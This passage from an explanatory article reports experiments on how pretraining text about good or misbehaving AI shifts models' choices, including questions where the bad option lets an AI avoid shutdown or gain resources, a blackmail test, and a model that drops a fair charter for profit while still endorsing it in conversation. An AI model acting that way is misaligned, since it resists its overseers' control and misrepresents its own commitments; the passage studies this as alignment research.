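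Each model then answered 4,174 questions by choosing between a good action and a bad one. The bad one would typically help an AI protect itself, gain resources or avoid shutdown. Only some questions matched situations in the invented documents. The table gives the percentage of bad choices. For the last column, Tice and colleagues had trained the models further as assistants and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

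| What the model read about AI | Matching questions | Other questions | Matching questions, after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Most AI text removed | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Extra text about misbehaving AI | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9 | 6 | 9 |

Ordinary writing about AI seems to have made the models behave worse, since removing it lowered the rate of bad choices. But Tice and colleagues removed nonfiction along with fiction, so the drop can't be attributed to either one alone. Adding text about misbehaving AI had a small effect, which disappeared on the other questions. Choosing at random would produce a bad choice half the time, so neither 45 nor 51 percent suggests a strong preference for bad behavior. After assistant training, the model trained on the extra bad examples even did better than the one trained on ordinary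 text.

The timing of the bad examples made a difference. When Tice and colleagues added them only in the last 1 percent of pretraining, the rate on matching questions reached 74 percent, and it was still 43 percent after assistant training. They could train each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Tice and colleagues also tried fiction by itself. For one set of 5,219 stories, they added friendly AIs to old novels, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These stories helped much less than the documents about specific dilemmas. They suggest this may be because most of the text in fiction is plot and scenery, or because such small models can't apply an example of everyday kindness to a crisis. If the first explanation is right, a model may learn less about how AIs behave from *Neuromancer* than from an encyclopedia's summary of it.

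OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test of the same invented documents on a larger model, about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. One copy trained on 340 million tokens about good AIs, another on the same amount about bad AIs, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason through problems, without safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies ranked in the expected order. On most tests that more closely resembled real conversations or office work, whether the documents were about good or bad AIs made little consistent difference.

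The copy trained on text about good AIs did best on a version of the blackmail test. But the copy trained on text about bad AIs also did substantially better than the copy trained on neither, whereas simple imitation would have produced the opposite result. OpenAI suggests that training on text about AI misbehavior of any kind may make the issue more prominent to the model, so that it learns good behavior faster later.

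The effect of the text a model is trained on also depends on the training that follows. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models assign crews to trading ships in an invented world. One model was trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a fair-minded charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest choice also followed the charter. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. They then repeated the training with 164 of the examples changed to favor profit over the charter, and the rate fell to 13 percent. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

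The documents a model learns from seem to matter most where later training leaves a question open, as Claude 4's training did for models acting on their own. A modest amount of the right training might undo any harm the old stories did.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of *Colossus*, *The Adolescence of P-1* or the *Terminator* films. Anthropic added stories without removing any, and Tice and colleagues removed HAL together with most other writing about AI. Measuring Skynet's influence would require training two models whose data differed only in whether it included text about Skynet. Each of Tice and colleagues' small models took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, and a search for "Skynet" would also return many jokes and text about satellites and surveillance cameras with the same name.
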